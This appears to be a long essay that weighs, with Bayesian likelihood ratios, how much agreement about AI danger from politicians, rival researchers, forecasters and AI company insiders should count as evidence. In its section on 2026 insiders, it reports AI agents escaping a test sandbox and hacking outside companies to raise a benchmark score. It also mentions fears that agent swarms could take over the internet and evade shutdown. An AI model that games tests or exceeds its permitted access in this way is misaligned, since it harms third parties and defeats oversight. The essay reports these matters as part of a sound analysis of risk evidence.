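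Neither Sanders nor Bannon speaks for his party's leadership. Sanders is an independent senator on the left of the Democratic caucus. Bannon has no government post, and he endorsed the central fear about AI on stage the day after the president he supports called it a hoax. Both come from the populist wings of their parties, where suspicion of technology billionaires is strongest.

We therefore cannot assume that Bannon raises false alarms as rarely as a cautious free-market Republican does. Kendal is closer to a reluctant witness, but his column did not discuss loss of control.

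Industry-friendly Republicans are the most likely reluctant camp, and most of their leaders have not joined in warning about AI. Using the earlier figures for a reluctant camp, the probability that it fails to warn is 60% if the danger is real and 95% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.63, which would lower a 10% estimate that the danger is real to about 7%. A reader who counts Bannon's warning as evidence from the right should also count Trump's dismissal, but give it little weight, because a president who hopes for growth and a lead over China would probably have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real.

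### An estimate for the two claims

The copying formula needs a small change here, because Sanders and Bannon are more likely to have drawn on the same researchers and campaigners than to have copied each other. Suppose a reader has already taken those people's warnings into account and wants to know how much more evidence the two camps' agreement provides. Each camp repeats the common source with probability *q* and otherwise judges for itself. If a camp that judges for itself would warn with probability *h* when a claim is true and *f* when it is false, its warning has a likelihood ratio of

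*(q + h(1 − q)) / (q + f(1 − q))*

If the camps have no other influence in common, we can multiply their two ratios. All the inputs below are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

The left is eager to say that AI companies need restraint, and would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false. The populist right, which has its own grievances against technology companies, would say so 60% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. The second claim, "AI may cause extinction", means here that the chance is high enough to deserve serious precautions. Each camp would make this claim 30% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false. These figures are lower because neither socialism nor conservatism gives much reason to predict extinction. The starting estimates are 50% for the restraint claim and 10% for the extinction claim.

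| Chance that each camp repeats the common source | Restraint: likelihood ratio | A prior of 50% becomes | Extinction: likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 59% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 55% | 1.4 | 13% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1 | 11% |

The coalition's history suggests using different rows of the table for the two claims. Unions, churches and conservative broadcasters seem to have decided separately that AI companies need restraint, so 20% is a reasonable guess for the level of copying on that claim. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because both camps would probably have criticised the companies even if the claim were false. Even with no copying, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.7.

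With no copying, agreement about extinction would have a likelihood ratio of 9. But Sanders cites researchers whenever he raises the danger, Allen doubts the danger, and no one has produced a separate conservative or socialist argument for it. A copying figure between 50% and 80% seems more realistic. That gives a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4, which raises a 10% estimate to between 11% and 13%.

Better judgement by the camps would make little difference. If each camp's false-alarm rate when judging for itself were 5% instead of 10%, the extinction ratio at 50% copying would rise only from 1.4 to 1.5. The table doesn't account for organisers choosing the speakers and signatories, which would lower the ratios, or for any reluctance to join an opponent's alarm, which would raise them. Someone who had never heard the researchers' warnings should change their view more than the table suggests, but most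 of that change would depend on how reliable the researchers are.

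## Researchers who disagree about AI risk

Sanders and Bannon rely on researchers for much of what they believe about losing control of AI, so agreement between researchers with opposed outlooks would be better evidence than agreement between the two of them. Some researchers have tried hard to agree and mostly failed, and anyone who cites agreement as evidence has to count those failures too.

If agreement would be evidence for a claim, a lack of agreement must be evidence against it. Suppose two camps of researchers would agree about a danger 50% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it is not. For a reader who starts with a 10% estimate that the danger is real, seeing them agree raises the estimate to 36%, and seeing them fail to agree lowers it to 6%. The chance of agreement is only 14%, so the estimate will probably fall slightly, but the possible rise and fall cancel out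 when weighted by their probabilities. A reader who expects to become more worried whether or not the researchers agree should therefore already be more worried.

How far the estimate should fall depends on how likely the camps were to agree in the first place.

| Relations between the camps | They agree if the danger is real | They agree if it is not | A prior of 10% after agreement | After no agreement |
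|---|---|---|---|---|
| They readily endorse each other's findings | 50% | 10% | 36% | 6% |
| Rivalry prevents four out of five agreements | 10% | 2% | 36% | 9% |
| They mean different things by "AI risk" | 12% | 10% | 12% | 10% |

Researchers compete for grants, jobs and attention, and may refuse to endorse a rival's warning even if they think it is true. Agreement between rivals is still as informative as it would be without the rivalry, but a lack of agreement is very weak evidence against the warning. If the camps define risk differently, neither agreement nor disagreement is much evidence, because they are answering different questions.

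### The pause letter

Two groups of researchers warn about AI. People in AI ethics mostly study harms from existing systems, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. People in AI safety mostly study how to keep more capable systems under control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that could have united them. It asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (Daily Nous, 2023) quotes part of the letter, which asks whether we should automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization".

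The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. But within days, the four published a statement against the letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. The summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it and calls for rules on transparency, accountability and labour practices.

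They also distrusted the organisers. Axbom (2023) quotes their description of the Future of Life Institute as "longtermist", meaning it gives great moral weight to the distant future. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

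The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accepted in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that AI posed risks involving misinformation, job losses and safety, but not in the way the letter implied. A researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who had spent years analysing language models, told Murray that the real danger was systems that seemed more reliable than they were.

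Researchers still disagreed in May, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna answered that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were the real threat, "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

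Only some of these reasons are evidence about the danger. When Bender and Hanna call extinction imaginary, they are judging the technology, and their view is evidence against the danger to the extent that they can judge the technology well. Mitchell's remark about privilege is a judgement about priorities, like that of a doctor who wants more money for flu than for Ebola without claiming that Ebola is harmless.

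Some people in both fields worried about both kinds of harm. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* describes a 2023 statement against AI harms signed by Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared the statement and cited a working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserve urgent attention. Signing the statement did not require agreeing with the working group.

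### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many ethics researchers believe that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of this argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and that distracts from present harms. The paper disputes both steps, arguing that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then made people worry more about extinction, and that more investment would not necessarily distract from present harms.

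Even if the distraction argument is correct, it concerns the effects of talking about a danger, not its size. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this complaint about a Nature editorial that told people to stop discussing an AI doomsday, and asks why we should not care about both short-term and long-term risks. These risks may also be connected. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), social and political damage from existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse.

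The distraction argument helps explain the lack of agreement. If ethics researchers expect that endorsing extinction warnings would harm the people they want to protect, they have a reason not to do it even if they think extinction is possible. Their silence would then be weak evidence about extinction risk, whether or not they are right about the distraction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing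 catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe.

One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

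The participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage, and they did not control any research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Ethics researchers have less reason to stay silent than they did in 2023 if they worry mainly about public opinion, but not if they worry about grants.

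### Researchers who rarely write together

Researchers in the two fields also mostly collaborate within their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out people with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If two groups of about equal size mixed at random, the figure would be around 50%.

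Links between AI safety and AI ethics often run through a few prolific people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of this concentration arises because research networks ordinarily include a few people with many co-authors. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

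The study may not have measured the divide over extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) checked 4,317 of the papers against its own narrower categories. It counted 81% of the ethics papers as ethics research but only 27% of the safety papers as safety research. Another 31% of the safety papers were about reliability, such as how well a system handles unusual inputs, and 32% were general machine learning. Someone who makes image classifiers more robust may have no opinion about superintelligence. The two groups also overlap, since 51% of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

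If the fields came to agree about loss of control, their separation would make the agreement more informative, provided the separation had reduced copying. In the earlier example of two fairly reliable camps, reducing the chance that one copies the other from 50% to 20% raises the joint likelihood ratio from 4.0 to 5.7. But people who never write together can still read each other's papers and test the same companies' models. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship does not measure every kind of intellectual exchange.

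Some researchers want the fields to share conferences, benchmarks and methods. Sharing these would make any later agreement between the fields less independent. It could still make the agreement better evidence, because varied critics catch more errors, but only if others listen to their objections. A shared benchmark could also lead both fields to miss the same problems.

### Eight weeks of argument

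*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most careful attempt to bring opposed camps together, which took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the unworried were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

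The participants had eight weeks to read, debate online and talk in pairs on video calls. On these calls, which usually had a moderator, each participant had to summarise the other's view. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

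| Question | Unworried median | Worried median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life miserable within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
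| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two camps barely changed their estimates, and some of the changes had nothing to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Different expectations about the next few years do not explain much of it either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The worried group gave this a 25% chance and the unworried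 group 1%. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The camps disagreed more deeply about whether extinction or survival needed explaining. Unworried participants tended to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has four items, each with an independent 50% chance. The list of failures gives a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of extinction. The list of successes gives the same chance of survival, and so about a 94% chance of extinction. Two people can therefore be equally unsure about every step and still reach opposite conclusions. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more, whereas the unworried group wanted demonstrations.

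Neither camp gave the other's opinion much weight. If three of five named researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) halved their own risk estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median unworried participant's would not change. Unworried participants would be most influenced by news that superforecasters had become more alarmed.

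*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If rational people start with identical priors, and their estimates and rationality are common knowledge, they must all arrive at the same probability. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The two camps knew each other's estimates and still disagreed, so they must have started from different priors or doubted each other's reasoning.

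For an outsider, the failure to converge is weak evidence in either direction. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the initial gap does not show how divided experts are in general. Each group heard the other's case and was not persuaded, which counts slightly against both the case for danger and the case for safety. Even scholars who jointly design research to settle a dispute often keep their opinions. In a survey for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses were that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

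The estimates may be unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that people can forecast technology over such long periods. The worried participants' median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37% when they spent ten minutes considering the effect of two escalating incidents in which AI killed people, but fell to 17% when they spent about an hour on a similar question.

In the table, the two camps substantially agree only about the long term. Over 1,000 years, the unworried group put the chance of a terrible outcome at 30% and the worried group at 40%, but their final estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of about 170. Whether experts agree that AI is dangerous therefore depends on the deadline. The long-term agreement is hard to use as evidence, though, because the unworried participants had read a series of essays on the importance of AI before they began.

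### Who was right about the near term?

The unworried participants had all taken part in a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, and some of its questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that superforecasters and specialists gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
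|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Specialists did better on all four questions. But all four results depended on how quickly AI improved in general, so together they provide little more evidence than one or two independent tests would. We could multiply the ratios, which would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, only if the questions were independent.

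Climate specialists, though, were less accurate than superforecasters about the price of green hydrogen and the growth of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, because both technologies advanced more slowly than expected. Over all 38 questions with answers, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. People's accuracy was also not clearly related to how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so the tournament offers little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust.

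Opposed camps can make the same mistake. The typical specialist expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and the typical superforecaster expected it in 2035. A reader in 2022 could have concluded that both camps agreed it was at least eight years away, but it took three.

On one question from the 2023 collaboration, the unworried group expected more of AI than the worried group did. It gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the worried group gave it 10%. Neither group thought that such a success would change its estimate of catastrophe much. The unworried group's median estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's would be slightly lower than if AI had failed.

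### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two other camps published conflicting accounts of AI's future in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI that automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of the pause letter, argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In a guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they also explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

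That July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which listed eleven points on which the camps agreed.

Both camps accept that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests may miss, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both think a secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities could be catastrophic. They also support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current AI control of critical systems. The agreement on these policies is incompletely theorized, since people can support them while expecting very different things from AI.

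The two camps' most striking agreement is that if someone built and deployed "strong AGI" in the next decade, the world would not be normal. They define strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. People can agree about what would follow from strong AGI and still estimate the risk very differently. Suppose two people think that strong AGI within ten years would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe. If one thinks it has a 60% chance of arriving by then and the other thinks 5%, their estimates of such a catastrophe are 12% and 1%.

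They still disagree about whether such AI will arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow real-world testing to limit AI's progress, and think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The other camp expects progress to accelerate once AI does AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claims that the concept of superintelligence is nearly meaningless and that people can control advanced AI without solving alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is helpful but expect much of the control over AI to come from other methods.

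The *AI 2027* team moved closer to its opponents' position during 2025. Between April and November, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself.

Events in 2026 tested the forecasts that both camps shared. Both thought it possible that AI would reach the top of most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on that test in November 2026, in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports new results in cryptography that one of Anthropic's models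 found, with proofs checked by computer. If such work counts as science, their forecast failed more than two years early.

### Agreement reached by argument

The two camps reached their eleven agreements by talking to each other, so we cannot multiply their likelihood ratios as if they had judged separately. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought members of both camps together and wrote the first draft of their joint article, which the others revised until it satisfied everyone. They were looking for points of agreement and could reword or drop whatever divided them, so their finding eleven is weak evidence that any given agreement is true.

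A stubborn sceptic's agreement can still be evidence when someone persuaded them. Suppose a well-informed critic would accept a sound argument 40% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. The critic's acceptance then favours the argument being sound by a likelihood ratio of 4, even if the critic heard the argument from its author. If the critic is tired of arguing, wants to appear reasonable or likes the author, they are more likely to accept an unsound argument, and the ratio falls.

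The most informative points of agreement are those that required a camp to concede something. Narayanan and Kapoor had little reason to exaggerate the problem of alignment, so their statement that it remains unsolved is stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's. Similarly, the claim that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 is more informative coming from the *AI 2027* camp, which accepted it "only barely". Neither camp had to concede anything to support better reporting by AI companies, so their agreement on that is less informative.

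## Company leaders who warn about their own product

Kapoor and Narayanan may have found it awkward to concede that alignment remains unsolved, but the concession cost them no money. AI executives seem to concede far more when they call their own product dangerous. Sanders wants to restrain their companies and the executives want them to grow, yet both say that people could lose control of advanced AI. They are divided mainly by interest rather than ideology. Their agreement is good evidence only if the executives have more to gain by denying the danger.

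### Statements against interest

American courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. If a dead shopkeeper's diary records a debt to a neighbour, a court may accept the entry as evidence of the debt, because people rarely falsely record that they owe money.

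A statement against the speaker's interest is good evidence only if the speaker really stands to lose by it when making it. A shopkeeper's record of a debt he owes would prove little if he was hiding money from a divorce court, because an invented debt would have helped him.

A statement that damages the speaker can also contain self-serving parts. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris admitted knowing about it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest covers only the parts of a confession that themselves damage the speaker. Blaming Williamson might have earned Harris a lighter sentence, so his admission did not make the accusation more credible.

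The exception also concerns what the speaker believed, and that belief may be false. A shopkeeper who was bad at arithmetic could have honestly recorded the wrong debt.

### What insiders said in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

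A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had 1,171 signatories. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but it asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so a person could sign while hoping that nobody would need the tools.

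Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%.

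The day after resigning, Coxon told *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026). His worry is better evidence about how carefully companies will work than about how dangerous advanced AI would be if handled carefully.

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and proposed that companies and then governments coordinate on the pace of development. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of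 Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

The leaders spoke again on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the legislation would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

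### Bootleggers and Baptists

David Sacks, the technology investor who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that are too high for the many businesses that make small custom models.

The economist Bruce Yandle described this kind of alliance in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was sinful, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers also wanted these laws, which closed their legal competitors for a day. Their shared support was no evidence that drinking on Sundays did any harm, since the bootleggers would have welcomed the laws either way. Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in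 2023.

Anthropic has something to gain from a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader may like a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up, and a company that has fallen behind may like one that slows the leader, so Altman and Musk could also have had commercial reasons to agree. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, his call for coordination was not a statement against Anthropic's interest.

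Some details are harder to explain as capture. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier, which would address much of Sacks's objection about start-ups. That exemption would not help large rivals or the makers of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry statement on such models and that Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models.

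A company that wanted regulation only to hurt its competitors would not restrict itself first. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators before any law required its rivals to do so, which is some evidence of sincerity. The strength of that evidence depends on what the evaluators can do. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. A company risks much less by inviting in evaluators who lack that power.

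The capture theory explains why an executive might exaggerate a danger, but it does not show that the danger is small. DuPont also stood to profit from limits on CFCs, and CFCs did destroy ozone. Sacks has the opposite incentive, since he reportedly stands to gain from deregulation.

### Is doom good advertising?

Some critics think executives talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. Quartz described an earlier essay by Amodei, which imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", as partly a positioning statement. An investor who reads that AI might overpower humanity may conclude that it could also do much profitable work. Companies that are about to sell shares also have a legal motive to disclose dangers, because investors can sue a company that hid a serious risk.

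It helps to separate the claim that AI is extremely capable from the claim that its makers cannot control it, as the Supreme Court separated the parts of Harris's confession. Capability helps sell AI, but a lack of control is a strange thing to advertise to a bank that is deciding whether to give AI agents access to its accounts. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan is therefore more credible as a statement against interest than Amodei's descriptions of geniuses. Amodei also gains nothing by admitting that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had occurred at Anthropic. His much longer passage about OpenAI's failure is not against his interest, because OpenAI is a competitor.

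Coxon denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt" and said that many executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press. If the warnings were only advertising, we would expect the opposite, with executives expressing more fear in public than in private. His claim is one former employee's account of private conversations, but it has some support. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Amodei confirmed part of that reporting.

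If the warnings are advertising, they have also gone badly in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found lawmakers in both parties and White House advisers fed up with the industry's leaders. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, complained to Amodei in October about "panic-inducing commentary". Under the hearsay rule's test, this backlash adds little to the weight of the September essay, because Amodei may not have expected it. By November he knew that warnings could anger Washington, and he issued another. But the backlash had several causes, including Anthropic's delay in telling officials about safety incidents that affected government websites, so it can't all be attributed to the warnings.

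### Who had something to lose?

An executive who calls for rules that bind every company may lose little. Employees with shares have more reason to protect their employer's reputation, but signing the July letter carried little risk to their jobs. Amodei signed it too, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes OpenAI's supportive response. Even so, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134 in an early copy of the list. About a quarter may therefore have feared repercussions, although anonymity also protected them. Nearly half of the signatories, 533, worked at Anthropic.

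Hubinger took a greater risk by publicly criticising his employer's preparations while still working there. Coxon gave up his job and his Anthropic shares. He told Mills that he had worked there for four months and that shares vest after six, so he lost less than someone with years of unvested shares would have. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which he also accused of acting irresponsibly.

University researchers usually have less money at stake than company leaders, whether they warn about AI or play down its risks. But a warning may bring them grants or attention, and they rarely see unreleased models. Hinton, a mixed case, left Google in 2023 and said he did so to speak freely about AI's dangers.

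To compare these speakers, we can separate what people believe from what they say. Suppose that someone in the field comes to believe in the danger 60% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not. "Real" means here, as it did for Sanders and Bannon, that the risk is high enough to deserve serious precautions. If a person speaks out with probability *s* when they believe in the danger and *t* when they do not, their warning has a likelihood ratio of

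*(0.6s + 0.4t) / (0.2s + 0.8t)*

The values of *s* and *t* in the table are guesses, and each row is about a person we picked before knowing whether they would speak.

| Who speaks | Chance if they believe it (*s*) | Chance if they do not (*t*) | Chance if the danger is not real | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who resigns and gives up shares | 1% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.8 | 24% |
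| A current employee who says the employer has no plan | 20% | 1% | 5% | 2.6 | 22% |
| An academic with no shares | 50% | 5% | 14% | 2.3 | 20% |
| An employee who signs a letter the employer supports | 50% | 15% | 22% | 1.6 | 15% |
| An executive who calls for rules on the whole industry | 70% | 35% | 42% | 1.3 | 13% |

The order of the rows is more trustworthy than the numbers. A large enough sacrifice can convince us that a speaker such as Coxon means what they say, which makes *t* zero. But sincere speakers can still be wrong, so the ratio can never exceed 0.6/0.2, or 3, which is the reliability of the belief itself.

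The ceiling may be lower for some insiders. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for responsible practices, so its staff probably worried about AI more than most engineers before they saw any of its models. If such a person had a 90% chance of believing in the danger when it was real and a 70% chance when it was not, even a sincere warning would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. A warning from someone who became convinced of the danger at a less worried company would be stronger evidence. Amodei's change of mind about a slowdown is also more informative than his long-standing concern. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, and he named the events that changed his view.

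Resignations have a selection problem too, since the public heard of Coxon because he quit. If 1,000 employees decided independently, the figures in the table imply that the chance of at least one resigning with a warning is about 88% when the danger is not real and almost 100% when it is. A resignation by somebody is therefore only 1.1 times as likely when the danger is real. The size of Coxon's audience does not make the evidence stronger. paddo reported that Coxon's first post got 169 million views within five days, but Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the reach of such stories partly to the fact that "fear sells".

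We also can't multiply the ratios in the table together, because these people work on the same models, read the same incident reports and talk to one another. If the errors of the 1,171 people who signed the July letter had a correlation of 0.3, the letter would provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent opinions.

### Why keep building?

Critics ask why executives would keep making AI more powerful if they believed it might kill everyone. Karpf remarks that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

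The usual explanation for why these leaders keep building is competition. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though each would rather both slowed down than both raced. The July letter describes this situation when it says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the company continues and 21% if it quits and leaves the field to less careful rivals. That executive could be terrified and still keep building. Amodei similarly argues that Anthropic can reduce the risk from the whole industry by setting an example that others follow.

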